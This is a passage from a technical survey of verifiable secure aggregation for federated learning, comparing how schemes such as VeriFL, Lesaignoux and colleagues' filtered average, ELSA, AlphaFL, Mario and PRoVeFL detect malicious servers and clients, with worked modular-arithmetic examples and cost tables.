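Qin and colleagues propose a statistical check for omitted updates. In every round, one secretly chosen client trains its update to react to a private signal, for example by labelling any picture with a small coloured square as a bird. When the new model arrives, this client tests whether the model reacts the same way. If the model doesn't, the server probably left out the client's update. Later training erases the reaction, so the signals don't build up in the model.

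A server that omits a fraction ρ of the clients in each of k rounds gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. If it omits 10% of the clients, the probability is 65% after 10 rounds and more than 99.99% after 100. A server that colludes with one client can safely omit others in the round when that client is the auditor.

The method mainly tests whether the auditor's own update reached the model. A server that includes every update and then adds a backdoor could leave the auditor's signal intact. The method also conflicts with input validation. The auditor multiplies its signal by 10 so that it survives the averaging, and the single-round backdoor attack that RoFL's norm bound blocks uses the same technique. A bound tight enough to stop attackers might therefore reject the auditor too.

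### What the checks cost

The next table gives the time each scheme adds to a round, excluding training and masking. LightVeriFL is a successor of VeriFL that also uses homomorphic hashes, and its figures come from tests by Qin and colleagues. The papers used different equipment, so small differences in time mean little.

| Scheme | Entries in the update | Preparing the proof | Checking the total | Extra data |
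|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightVeriFL | about 270,000 | 36 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 KB |
| LightVeriFL | about 11 million | 1,809 s | 72 s | 1.3 KB |
| Bottoni and colleagues | 1 million | 2.8 s | 0.01 s | 2.8 KB |
| Zhou | 20,000 | 0.008 s | 0.010 s | 8 bytes |
| Zhou | 80,000 | 0.032 s | 0.038 s | 8 bytes |
| Qin and colleagues | about 11 million | 0.9 s | 0.1 s | none |

LightVeriFL's half-hour for the largest model would take up most of many training rounds. Zhou's tags took about 0.4 microseconds per entry to prepare, hundreds of times less than LightVeriFL's hashes, but the clients must share a secret key. Bottoni and colleagues report times in between, but they used a machine with 32 virtual processors, so a smaller computer would take longer.

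The number of clients matters much less than the length of the update. Zhou's figures are for 1,000 clients, 5% of whom drop out, but a client's own work doesn't depend on the number of clients. The computation server needed 0.27 seconds per round and the verification server 0.38 seconds. In the scheme by Bottoni and colleagues, the server took 2 milliseconds to combine the signatures of 100 clients and 15 milliseconds for 1,000.

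All the cryptographic checks work on whole numbers, so clients must first round their parameters. Bottoni and colleagues found that keeping four decimal places left accuracy unchanged, but keeping only two reduced accuracy on the CIFAR photographs from 79% to 10%, no better than guessing.

These checks take far less computing time than proving that an input is valid. An ACORN client spent 18.8 seconds on an update of 65,000 entries, while a client in Zhou's scheme needs about 0.07 seconds to make and check a tag for 80,000. The gap narrows or disappears for schemes with public hashes.

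### How a false model can expose private data

Result verification also protects privacy, because clients in federated learning train on the model the server sends them. Bottoni and colleagues mention "weight trap attacks", in which a server alters the model's weights to make later privacy attacks easier.

The server can also send different models to different clients. Suppose it sends client 3 the true model, and sends clients 1 and 2 a version whose units never switch on. Training doesn't change the weights of such units, so clients 1 and 2 compute updates of 0. The masks cancel as usual, and the total is 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The server has learned client 3's update without breaking the secure aggregation. A range check wouldn't help, because 0 is a valid input.

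Clients can block this attack if they verify the total and apply it to the previous model themselves, instead of accepting a finished model from the server. The repaired VeriFL ensures that all honest clients whose check succeeds have the same total. The clients must also have started from the same model. In Zhou's scheme, each of the two servers sends the clients a random seed, and the clients generate the first model from both seeds, so neither server can choose it alone. If the clients start from a ready-made model, they download it from a public source.

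This protection suits hospitals that take part in every round better than phones that take part in only one. A phone that joins at round 500 can't trace the model back through the 499 earlier totals. Zhou's scheme lets a newcomer check the current model with the shared key, which again assumes that no other client has leaked the key.

Even a correct total that is the same for every client can reveal private data. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a malicious server reconstructed clients' data from aggregated updates. FOVA therefore hides the total from the server, using encryption that lets the server add updates it can't read. Zhou's two servers don't learn the total either. This suits a rented server, since only the clients need the result. But the server can no longer detect an absurd total and repeat the round, as Bonawitz and colleagues proposed in 2017, so the clients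 have to look for signs of a bad input themselves.

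## Checking both when the aggregator may see the updates

VeriFL's clients can catch a server that adds the updates incorrectly, but they can't tell whether another client has sent a harmful update, because nobody sees the updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues check both the clients and the server by letting the server, which they call the aggregator, see every client's update in the clear. Other clients and outside auditors see only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which let them verify that the aggregator removed suspicious updates by the agreed rule and averaged the rest correctly.

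The protocol assumes that up to half of the clients may be malicious and collude, and that the aggregator may do anything it can to make honest clients accept a bad model, such as reporting a wrong average, tampering with the filter or leaving clients out. Lesaignoux and colleagues thought that also hiding the updates from the aggregator would be too much for one paper, though they expect some of their techniques to carry over.

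An aggregator can learn a lot from plain updates. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that train a shared detector of network intrusions. An attacker who saw a site's updates could estimate its mix of traffic types, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the estimates and the truth (1 is perfect agreement). The protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore suits a consortium that trusts the aggregator to keep data confidential but wants proof that its arithmetic is correct, such as hospitals whose aggregator already handles their patient records under contract.

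### From updates to a filtered average

Suppose four clients hold updates of two numbers each. Clients 1 to 3 are honest and hold (3, 4), (4, 3) and (8, 6). Client 4 is malicious and sends (−4, 3).

1. Each client scales its update to a standard length, here 10, which gives (6, 8), (8, 6), (8, 6) and (−8, 6). It publishes a commitment to every entry and one to the original length, which is 5, 5, 10 or 5. It sends the numbers themselves to the aggregator.
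2. The aggregator checks that every scaled update has length 10 and adds them up to get a reference, (14, 26).
3. It scores each update by its cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The scores are 0.99, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.15.
4. It drops every update that scores below a public threshold, say 0.8. It returns the others to their original lengths and averages them. They add up to (15, 13), and dividing by 3 and rounding gives (5, 4).

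Because of the scaling, every client has the same weight in the reference, and a malicious client can't skew it by sending an enormous update. Comparing each update with the reference also takes less computation than comparing every pair of clients. With 1,000 clients, it takes 1,000 comparisons instead of about 500,000.

### Proving each step

The aggregator has to prove that it followed these steps without revealing the updates. Anyone can add up the clients' commitments to get commitments to the reference, so that step needs no proof. The aggregator then commits to the inner product of each client's scaled update and the reference, which is 6 × 14 + 8 × 26 = 292 for client 1 and 44 for client 4. It proves that these numbers match the earlier commitments.

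A cosine involves a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove on hidden whole numbers, so Lesaignoux and colleagues square the comparison. The reference has a squared length of 14² + 26² = 872. A score is at least 0.8 exactly when the inner product isn't negative and its square is at least

0.8² × 10² × 872 = 55,808.

Client 1 passes with 292² = 85,264, and client 4 fails with 44² = 1,936. The sign condition excludes updates that point the opposite way, because their squares can also be large.

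The aggregator commits to a bit for each client, 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, and proves that the bit agrees with the comparison without revealing the bit. It multiplies each update by the client's bit, so rejected updates add nothing to the sum.

Even the number of accepted clients stays hidden. The commitments to the bits add up to a commitment to 3. To show that 13 divided by the hidden 3 rounds to 4, the aggregator proves that 2 × (3 × 4 − 13) = −2 lies between −3 and 3. If it claimed 5 instead, the expression would equal 4 and the proof would fail. Finally, the aggregator opens the commitments to the average, (5, 4).

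Hiding which updates failed spares clients public embarrassment. It also keeps attackers from using that information to learn how far they can go before the filter catches them.

### A closed list of clients

In VeriFL, the server can ignore a client and claim that the client lost its connection. Here, each client signs its commitments and posts them to an append-only bulletin board before a deadline. The list for the round contains every validly signed submission on the board at the deadline, and the verifiers use this list to determine what the aggregator must prove. If the aggregator left out client 1, its proof would use a reference of (8, 18) instead of (14, 26), and the verifiers would reject it.

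The signatures also cover the round number, so the aggregator can't reuse an old submission. Participants who want to stay anonymous can use group signatures, which prove that some member of the group signed but not which one. A variant reveals when one member submits twice in the same round.

The clients now depend on the board to show everyone the same records and accept every client's submission in time. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest using a blockchain for this, or a broadcast channel if the clients know one another.

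A closed list also gives a malicious client a way to hold up the round. If a client's scaled update has the wrong length, the aggregator stops and opens the faulty commitments as evidence. But a client could post its commitments and never send the aggregator the numbers needed to open them. The aggregator then couldn't complete the proof, and nobody else could tell whether the client had withheld the numbers or the aggregator was lying. Consortium members can settle the dispute by telephone, but that isn't possible in an app with a million users.

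### When the aggregator and a client collude

The filter's comparison is correct only if every scaled update has length 10, and in the basic protocol only the aggregator checks this. Suppose the aggregator colludes with client 4, which commits to (−80, 60), ten times too long. The reference becomes (−58, 80), and to pass the filter, an update's inner product with it must now have a square of at least 624,896. Client 4's inner product is 9,440, whose square is about 89 million. The honest clients' squares are 85,264, 256 and 256, so the filter rejects all three. The average then consists of client 4's update alone, yet all of the aggregator's proofs are valid.

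An optional extension prevents this by having each client prove in zero knowledge that its scaled update has the standard length, up to rounding error, and that none of its entries exceeds that length. The security theorem requires either these proofs or the assumption that the aggregator doesn't help a client submit a wrongly scaled update.

The input proofs also allow oversized updates, because the filter tests an update's direction but not its original length. If client 4 submits (0, 100), which scales to (0, 10), the reference becomes (22, 30), client 4 scores 0.81 and passes, and the average changes from (5, 4) to (4, 28). Lesaignoux and colleagues confine all hidden values to public ranges so that nothing wraps around the modulus, but they set no tighter limit on the length. A norm bound would fix this with little overhead, since it concerns a single committed number per client. Aljumaily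 and colleagues test both direction and length, and reject any update more than 3.5 times as long as their reference.

A colluding aggregator could also show client 4 the honest updates before the deadline, so that client 4 can choose its own update based on them. The clients can prevent this by posting their commitments first and sending their updates only after the list of commitments has closed.

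### Why the filter has to be simple

The protocol simplifies *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence designed without verification in mind. FLAegis turns each update into a string of letters that stand for ranges of values, and compares the strings of every pair of clients. It then groups the clients with spectral clustering, which involves computing the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. It combines the remaining updates by using a Fourier transform to estimate, for each parameter, the point where the clients' values are densest.

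All of this is easy for a server that can see the numbers but hard to prove about hidden ones. When a program sorts a list, the results of earlier comparisons determine which ones it makes next. A proof can't branch on the data like this, because the path taken would reveal something about them. It has to cover a fixed sequence of steps that works for every possible list, and an algorithm that normally repeats until it converges has to run for a fixed number of rounds.

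A single comparison also takes a lot of work to prove. To show that one hidden number is at least as large as another, the prover has to show that their difference isn't negative, usually by proving a statement about each bit of the difference.

The median is a simple, well-known defence, but proving it takes roughly 150 times as much work as proving the threshold filter, counted in bits compared. The server takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter, so a few extreme values have little effect. To prove a median, the aggregator could skip the sorting, but it would still have to show on which side of the median each client's value lies. With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is 100 million comparisons of numbers with about 25 bits. The threshold filter takes two long comparisons per client, 200 in all, and its division by a hidden count adds two per parameter on numbers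 of only about 8 bits.

Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, requires the distance between every pair of clients and then a ranking of those distances.

### How much accuracy the simpler filter costs

Lesaignoux and colleagues trained three models: one on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), one on the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and one on artificial tabular data. The last two had 20 clients each. For FEMNIST, the main text gives 30 clients and an appendix gives 50. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. These clients used six attacks: training on wrong labels, all copying the same honest client, and sending four kinds of crafted updates, most of them designed to do damage while staying close to the normal spread of updates.

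The next table gives the loss of accuracy compared with training without an attack, averaged over datasets, attacks and shares of malicious clients.

| Defence | Average loss of accuracy | Others can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| FLAegis | 0.0182 | no |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | 0.0267 | yes |
| Median | 0.0282 | no |
| Krum | 0.0414 | no |
| Lomar | 0.1041 | no |
| M3D-FL | 0.1952 | no |
| SafeFL | 0.2187 | no |

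Switching to a provable filter therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The new filter's lead over the median is too small to mean much, but the median is far harder to prove. The three methods at the bottom did well against some attacks and failed badly against others, while the new filter never failed that badly. Compared with the simple rules, it did worst on the tabular data, where one attack by 40% of the clients reduced its accuracy to about 0.8, while the median and Krum stayed at around 0.87 to 0.90.

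None of the attacks in these tests targeted this filter or planted a backdoor. Aljumaily and colleagues tried both kinds of attack against their own filter, which also compares directions, and backdoors got through. When they used the previous round's total as the reference, attackers steered it until the filter accepted them and rejected honest sites. The detector's macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over all classes, fell from about 0.7 without an attack to 0.012. They avoided this with a reference that the servers compute on a small clean dataset, which somebody has to supply and protect. Lesaignoux and colleagues use the current round's mean, which attackers can't see in advance but do contribute to.

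### How much precision fits in the modulus

The commitments hold whole numbers modulo a large prime q, so the clients multiply their scaled entries by 2^λ and round them, where λ is the number of binary places they keep. No value in a proof may reach q/2, or it could wrap around and a false statement could look true. For N clients and d parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues bound the largest value, which occurs in the threshold comparison, and require

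d² × N² × 2^(8λ) < q/2.

With about a thousand clients (N = 2¹⁰), a million parameters (d = 2²⁰) and a 256-bit group, q/2 is about 2²⁵⁵. The factors d² = 2⁴⁰ and N² = 2²⁰ use 60 of the 255 bits, leaving 195. Each binary place takes eight bits, so at most 24 places fit (192 bits).

This is enough. In a vector of length 1 with a million entries, a typical entry is about 0.001, or roughly 16,000 after multiplication by 2²⁴. Rounding changes such an entry by at most 0.003%. The bound is also looser than necessary because it allows for every entry being at its maximum at once, which is impossible in a vector of fixed length.

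The prototype has a lower limit. It uses a 224-bit group and 23 places, so the bound limits the number of clients times the number of parameters to about 740,000. With 20 clients, the model can have at most about 37,000 parameters.

### What the proofs cost

The prototype, written in Python and run on a laptop processor, produced and verified its proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the times on a large cloud server by counting operations:

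| Parameters | Clients | Aggregator's proof | Verifying it | One client's input proof | Verifying all input proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 16 s | 168 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

The input proofs roughly triple a verifier's work, from 14 minutes to 42 in the largest case. Each client that does its own checking has to spend that time in every round. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider minutes or even hours acceptable for projects such as medical imaging, where hospitals spend far longer collecting the scans. In practice, the clients would probably share an auditor.

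The aggregator could avoid much of this work by revealing more. If it published the mean update, the clients could use much shorter commitments, and if it named the clients it rejected, it wouldn't have to hide its selection. But the mean could help attackers infer private data, and the list of rejected clients is also sensitive.

### One commitment for both checks

Protocols that hide the updates from the server and only need a plain sum can use far shorter commitments. In ACORN and Armadillo, each client already commits to its update with a single vector commitment, which only the server uses, and only to check inputs. These commitments can be combined into a commitment to the sum, so clients could also use them to check the total.

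In a small version with arithmetic modulo 59, a commitment to the number x is 2ˣ × 6ʳ, where r is a random number that hides x. The clients with inputs 3, 5 and 4 pick the random numbers 2, 1 and 3, so their commitments are 52, 15 and 34, whose product is 29. The server announces the total, 12, and the sum of the random numbers, 6. Anyone can compute 2¹² × 6⁶, which is also 29, and accept the total. If the server announces 30 instead of 12, the result is 26 and the check fails. In a group of realistic size, the server can't find another random number that makes 30 pass the check, for the same reason that it can't forge VeriFL's hashes.

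One 32-byte commitment per client takes up 32 kilobytes for 1,000 clients. The protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues uses one commitment per entry instead. Bell and colleagues put the size of such commitments at over 33 megabytes for a single client with about a million entries. For 1,000 clients that is over 33 gigabytes per round, about a million times as much.

The clients wouldn't have to compute anything new, because they already make the commitments for their input proofs. Whoever checks the total would do one exponentiation per entry, as in VeriFL. The norm-bound proofs would also keep a malicious client from making the total wrap around the modulus, which VeriFL can't prevent.

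*Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* (2023) presents e-SeaFL, in which vector commitments let the participants check the server's total, while ACORN and Armadillo use them to validate inputs. Combining both checks in a single-server protocol would take three additions.

Everyone has to multiply the same commitments, so they need an agreed list of clients. If the server handed out the commitments itself, it could drop a client or show different lists to different people. A bulletin board with a deadline would prevent this, as would a round of signatures like the one in the repaired VeriFL. Either would add work for Armadillo's ordinary clients, which now send one message and leave.

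To open the product, the server needs the sum of the random numbers, 6, but it must not learn the individual numbers 2, 1 and 3. If it knew that client 3 had used 3, it could try the eleven allowed inputs until one gave 34. Armadillo's committee already adds up pieces of the clients' keys without seeing any key, and it could in principle handle each client's random number the same way. Each client would have to prove that it had shared the right number, or a malicious client could make an honest server fail the check.

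Two recent designs solve part of this with a second server. In PVBRF-ID, each site splits its update into shares for two servers and posts a commitment to each share on a public board. Each server publishes the subtotal of its shares and the sum of the random numbers used to commit to them, and anyone can check these against the product of the commitments. A server can safely know the random number used to commit to a share because the share is itself random.

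*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives one server the encrypted updates and the other only the clients' short keys. The second server sends the first the sum of the keys and the sum of the matching random numbers, and the first checks both sums against the commitments that the clients used in their input proofs. One set of commitments thus serves both checks, but it verifies the sum of the keys rather than the final total. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou write that participants can also check the final total with commitments, but their step-by-step protocol ends when the first server decodes that total, and the second server never receives the random numbers for the commitments to the updates.

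Someone other than the server needs to check the input proofs. If the server colludes with client 3 and accepts a sealed 54, the commitments open correctly to 62 and every client accepts the total. PVBRF-ID has a similar gap: its public audit catches a server that leaves out an accepted site, but a server that cheats during the joint test of an update can change the verdict undetected. Aljumaily and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both servers follow the protocol.

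An outside auditor could check Armadillo's proofs fairly quickly, since Ma and colleagues report that each additional client adds only a few milliseconds when the server verifies the proofs in a batch. The norm bound concerns only the commitment, so the auditor wouldn't need the long ciphertexts. But Armadillo merges all of a client's statements into one proof, so its designers would first have to separate them.

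Even with all three additions, Armadillo would protect the total from a malicious server but the clients' privacy only from a semi-honest one, because of the conflict between input proofs and privacy proofs. TAPAS, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, avoids that conflict by using commitments that the simulator in the privacy proof can reopen to a different value, a remedy that Ma and colleagues had mentioned. TAPAS protects the clients' inputs from a malicious server if the other server is honest.

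## Checking both with several servers: Mario, AlphaFL and PRoVeFL

TAPAS uses a second server to protect the clients' keys. Extra servers can also check the first one's work. Prio's servers test the clients' inputs together but trust one another's arithmetic. If they could check the arithmetic too, they would catch both the client that submits 54 and the server that announces 30, and the clients could go offline after uploading their data.

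How the servers can respond to cheating depends on how many of them are honest. Suppose five servers compute the total of 3, 5 and 4, and two of them are malicious. The three honest servers report 12 and the other two report 30, so the clients can accept the majority's answer. This relies on more than half the servers being honest, which cryptographers call an honest-majority assumption.

If one of two servers is honest and they report totals of 12 and 30, an outsider can't tell which is right. The honest server can stop the round but can't finish it alone, because a server with that power could also read individual inputs, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh pointed out. Designs that need only one honest server therefore prevent a false total but can't guarantee that the round produces one.

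### ELSA: privacy without a correct total

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is a two-server system that bounds the length of each update and is fast enough for federated learning. It builds on Prio+, a variant of Prio in which each client writes every entry in binary and splits each bit between the servers. If the rule allows values up to 7, the servers accept only three bits per entry, so a client cannot submit 54.

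To add the entries, the servers must turn the bits back into ordinary shares. A bit that the client split into x₀ and x₁ equals x₀ + x₁ − 2x₀x₁, and computing the last term takes a number from each server. In Prio+, a malicious server can use this step to spy on clients. It adds an error to its message, and the error affects the total only if the other server's bit is 1, so a wrong total reveals that bit.

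ELSA's defence relies on the client, which supplies both the bits and the random numbers that the servers use. The client can therefore work out every message that the servers should exchange about its update, and it sends both servers a fingerprint of those messages. If the messages that the honest server sees don't match the fingerprint, that server drops the client's update before the result of the test can reveal anything. If it has to drop too many clients, it aborts the round. This protection adds 7% to 25% to the running time.

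The fingerprints can't cover the last step, where the servers add up all the updates, because no client knows the others' inputs. A malicious server can therefore still falsify its subtotal undetected, as in Prio. Rathee and colleagues guarantee a correct total and norm check only if both servers follow the protocol. If one is malicious, they guarantee only privacy.

### AlphaFL: tags that expose a changed share

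*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh et al., 2025) describes ELSA's security against malicious servers as incomplete. AlphaFL also uses two servers, but each holds a share of every number and a share of that number's tag. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, as in Zhou's scheme, and each server knows only part of the key.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the key is 13, of which server A holds 5 and server B holds 8. Their shares of the total, 12, are 40 and 69. The tag is 12 × 13 = 156, or 59, and their shares of it are 20 and 39. To check the total, each server multiplies it by its part of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag:

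- server A gets 20 − 12 × 5 = −40, which is 57;
- server B gets 39 − 12 × 8 = −57, which is 40.

The results add up to 97, which is 0 modulo 97, so the servers accept the total. Now server A adds 18 to its share, which makes the total 30. Server A gets 20 − 30 × 5 = −130, which is 64 modulo 97, and server B gets 39 − 30 × 8 = −201, which is 90. These add up to 154, which is 57, so server B rejects the total. To hide the change, server A would have to add 18 × 13 to its share of the tag, but it knows only its own share of the 13, which is 5.

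The tags cover the norm check as well as the final addition. If a test fails, the honest server aborts, and the clients get no new model. A client that downloads the finished model from only one server still has to trust that server, so it should compare the copies from both.

The weak point is how the clients' inputs get their tags. In AlphaFL's fast version, the servers give every client the whole key, and each client makes its own tags. This is safe if the attacker controls either one server or some clients, but not both. If a client gives a server the key, that server can forge any total, as in Zhou's scheme. In the collusion-proof version, the clients and servers compute the tags through a protocol that reveals the whole key to nobody. That protocol takes up about 96% of the running time and the traffic.

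Jiang and colleagues compared both versions with earlier systems on one machine with a simulated fast network. The next table gives their results for 40 clients and 100,000 parameters. The times leave out AlphaFL's preprocessing, in which the servers prepare random numbers in advance.

| System | Time | Data sent | Catches bad inputs | Catches a false total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prio+ | 23.8 s | 2.2 GB | yes | no |
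| ELSA | 4.0 s | 3.3 GB | yes | no |
| AlphaFL, fast version | 7.2 s | 3.1 GB | yes | yes |
| AlphaFL, collusion-proof version | 111 s | 129 GB | yes | yes |
| VeriFL | 9.5 s | 0.04 GB | no | yes |

In the setting without collusion, checking the total made AlphaFL 25% to 79% slower than ELSA across all the tests. That is a modest slowdown for a guarantee ELSA lacks, but protecting against collusion adds a large overhead.

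AlphaFL also hides its norm bound and, unlike ELSA, doesn't reveal which clients failed the test, so attackers can't probe for the bound. Its servers multiply each update by a hidden 0 or 1, as the aggregator does in the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, and reveal only how many updates they accepted.

The bound is weak because it is the average length of the round's updates. If three honest updates have length 5 and two malicious ones have lengths 1,000 and 200, the average is 243, so the servers reject the longest update but accept the one of length 200. The bound also excludes honest clients whose updates are longer than average. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of a better bound to other research, and the tags would work with any bound the servers can compute. In June 2026 Jiang and colleagues extended the paper with further security analysis and proofs.

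### Mario: a correct total despite malicious servers

*Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, 2024) goes further and delivers a correct total even if some servers cheat, as long as fewer than half do. The servers jointly create a key for an encryption scheme that lets ciphertexts be added together. Anyone can encrypt, but decryption requires a threshold number of servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, two malicious servers can't decrypt anything, and the three honest ones can decrypt the total without them.

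A round works as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its update and sends it to a leading server, which forwards it to the others. The client also sends the others a hash of the ciphertext, so that they can tell if the leader has altered it.
2. The client proves that it encrypted its update correctly and that every entry is within range, using methods from ACORN. The servers drop clients whose proofs fail and add up the remaining ciphertexts.
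3. Before decrypting, each server checks that the ciphertext really is the sum. Otherwise a malicious server could submit one client's ciphertext and have the others decrypt it.
4. The servers that decrypt prove that they did so correctly. If a proof fails, the server collecting the results replaces the one that sent it.
5. Every server sends the clients a hash of its total. Each client picks the most common hash and downloads the total from a server that sent it.

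If two of the five servers announce 30, a client sees three matching hashes for 12 and ignores the other two. Comparing these short hashes is the only check the clients do.

In a simulation with 30 servers, at least 16 of them honest, a server had to replace decryptors about three times before every member of its group was honest. The decryption threshold also sets a trade-off between privacy and delivering the result. If all five servers must take part in decryption, the inputs stay private even if four are malicious, but any one server can block the result.

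The first step leaves a gap in this guarantee because, as Nguyen and colleagues specify it, a server aborts if a ciphertext doesn't match its hash. A malicious client could cause this by sending the leader one ciphertext and the other servers the hash of another, or a malicious leader could alter a ciphertext. To deliver a total every time, the servers would need a way to agree on which clients to leave out, like Armadillo's complaint step.

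### PRoVeFL: sorting disguised numbers

ELSA, AlphaFL and Mario only limit the size of updates. *PRoVeFL*, published in July 2026, also supports filters that compare clients with one another. Its servers sort disguised numbers in the clear to avoid sorting hidden data. It uses two or more servers and assumes at least one is honest.

One of its filters is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. For the inputs 3, 5 and 4, it drops 3 and 5 and returns 4. With two servers, a small version works like this:

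1. The servers create a joint key. Anyone can encrypt with its public part, but decryption takes a contribution from every server.
2. Each server picks a secret number, say 2 and 3, and publishes it in encrypted form. Their sum, 5, is the multiplier for the round, and neither server knows it. Each server also publishes 2 raised to its secret number, which gives 4 and 8. The product, 32, is 2⁵ and serves as a public base for commitments.
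3. Each client multiplies the encrypted 5 by its input, which the encryption allows it to do without seeing the 5. The servers receive encryptions of 15, 25 and 20. Each client also publishes a commitment, which is 32 raised to its input, modulo 59. The commitments are 23, 11 and 28.
4. To compare clients 2 and 3, a server subtracts one ciphertext from the other, and both servers decrypt the result, 25 − 20 = 5. It is positive, so client 2 has the larger input.
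5. The other server checks the 5 against the commitments. Client 3's commitment times 2⁵ is 28 × 32 = 896, or 11 modulo 59, which is client 2's commitment, so the check passes.
6. Once the servers know the order, they drop the extremes and average the other encrypted values.

For long updates, each server handles a different part of the vector, so adding servers spreads the work. A sorting network reduces the number of comparisons.

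Suppose the server in step 4 tampers with the subtraction and the result is −5. Client 3 would then seem to have the largest input, and the trimmed mean would be 5 instead of 4. If −5 were correct, client 3's commitment would equal client 2's commitment times 2⁵, which is 11 × 32 = 352, or 57 modulo 59. Client 3's commitment is 28, so the honest server detects the mismatch and withholds its contribution to further decryption, and the round ends without a result.

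The same test works for other filters. For Krum, the servers decrypt squared differences, and the check uses a pairing, an operation that can verify that sealed numbers were multiplied correctly.

Only the honest server learns why the round failed, and it can't be sure who was responsible. A malicious client that encrypts one number and commits to another causes the same mismatch, and PRoVeFL doesn't require clients to prove that the two numbers agree. A single client could therefore stop every round it joins. The integrity proof covers only the decrypted comparisons, not the average in step 6, although the servers could also check that average against the commitments.

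### What the disguised numbers reveal

The commitments are PRoVeFL's biggest problem. The base, 32, is public, so anyone can compute its powers modulo 59, which begin 32, 21 and 23. The third power matches client 1's commitment, so client 1's input is 3. Guo found this flaw in the original VeriFL, where one hash covered a whole vector, but PRoVeFL's clients commit to each entry separately, so an attacker can guess one entry at a time.

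The privacy proof relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, but they are hard to compute only when the exponents are large and unpredictable. A standard shortcut can recover a 32-bit entry from its commitment with on the order of 100,000 multiplications. Adding a random number to each commitment, as in ACORN, would hide the entries, but the servers would then need another way to run their check.

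Even if the commitments were fixed, the masked differences would still share one multiplier. In the example, the masked differences between the three clients are 5, 5 and 10, so the servers can see that client 3's input lies exactly halfway between the other two. If the inputs are whole numbers, the multiplier is probably the largest number that divides all the differences, which here is 5.

The leak is worse with FLTrust, another filter that PRoVeFL supports. FLTrust scores each update by its similarity to a reference that the servers compute on clean data. For each entry of the update, the servers decrypt its product with the multiplier and the matching entry of the reference. They know the reference, so they can divide it out and obtain the whole update, scaled by the unknown multiplier. Scaling doesn't change zeros, so in the phone keyboard example from the first section, the servers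 could often tell which words a user had typed.

*PRoVeFL* recognizes part of this problem. A client that colludes with a server knows its own update, so the two could divide it out and find the multiplier. *PRoVeFL* therefore adds a small random number to each masked value. This number must be smaller than half the smallest gap between two values so that the servers still sort them correctly, and that limit makes it weak protection.

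Suppose the multiplier is 1,000, the inputs are whole numbers and the random numbers go up to 499. Two colluding clients know that their inputs differ by 100, and the servers see this difference as 100,300. Dividing by 100 gives 1,003, close enough to the true multiplier. If another difference appears as 7,450, dividing by 1,003 gives 7.4, so the true difference is 7. Doing the same with the difference between a colluding client's input and an honest client's input would reveal the honest input. The random numbers also interfere with the check in step 5, which expects exact multiples, and the protocol has no step to correct for them.

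PRoVeFL's privacy proof treats each masked value as uniformly random modulo a large prime. But the filter needs the order of the original differences, and sorting random values doesn't recover it. Modulo 97, a multiplier of 30 turns the differences 1, 2 and 4 into 30, 60 and 23, which are out of order. The filter works only if the products are too small to wrap around the modulus, but then they also preserve the ratios between the differences. As specified, PRoVeFL therefore doesn't justify its claim that updates stay private as long as one server is honest.

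### What the speed comparisons leave out

The systems make different promises, so their relative speeds mean little without the assumptions behind them.

| System | Inputs stay private if | Announced total is correct if | If a server falsifies the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio+ | both servers follow the protocol | both servers follow the protocol | nobody notices |
| ELSA | one of two servers is honest | both servers follow the protocol | nobody notices |
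| AlphaFL, fast version | one server is honest and no server colludes with a client | the same condition holds | the honest server aborts |
| AlphaFL, collusion-proof version | one of two servers is honest | one of two servers is honest | the honest server aborts |
| Mario | fewer servers are malicious than the threshold | fewer than half the servers are malicious | the clients still get the correct total |
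| PRoVeFL | one server is honest (doubtful) | one server is honest | the honest server aborts |

Nguyen and colleagues report that Mario is 3.40 times faster than ELSA and 283.4 times faster than Prio+. They ran the systems on a desktop computer with 1,000 clients and updates of about 44,000 entries. Mario took 11.4 seconds and ELSA 38.7 seconds, but Mario ran without input validation, which is part of ELSA's design. With validation, Mario took 123 seconds, about three times as long as ELSA, though it protects the total as well as the inputs.

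The comparison with Prio+ is even less equal. Mario takes 0.18 seconds and Prio+ takes 51 seconds, but Mario's time is for a version that assumes honest-but-curious servers and doesn't validate inputs, while Prio+ limits the size of every entry. Neither time includes a defence against malicious servers.

Mario's input proofs also require a lot of computation from clients. Nguyen and colleagues estimate, partly from ACORN's published figures, that a client needs 94 seconds for about 65,000 entries and 25 minutes for a million. That is about five times as long as in ACORN-detect, because Mario's clients also prove that they encrypted correctly.

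PRoVeFL is up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each PRoVeFL server took 3.5 seconds, compared with 31.4 seconds for ELSA and 458 seconds for Prio. All three used a simple limit on the size of entries, since ELSA doesn't support the more complex filters. But the ELSA and Prio figures are identical to those Rathee and colleagues published in 2023 from tests on 32-processor cloud servers in Ohio and Virginia. The PRoVeFL tests ran on a machine with 112 logical processors, so some of the difference may come from the hardware and the network.

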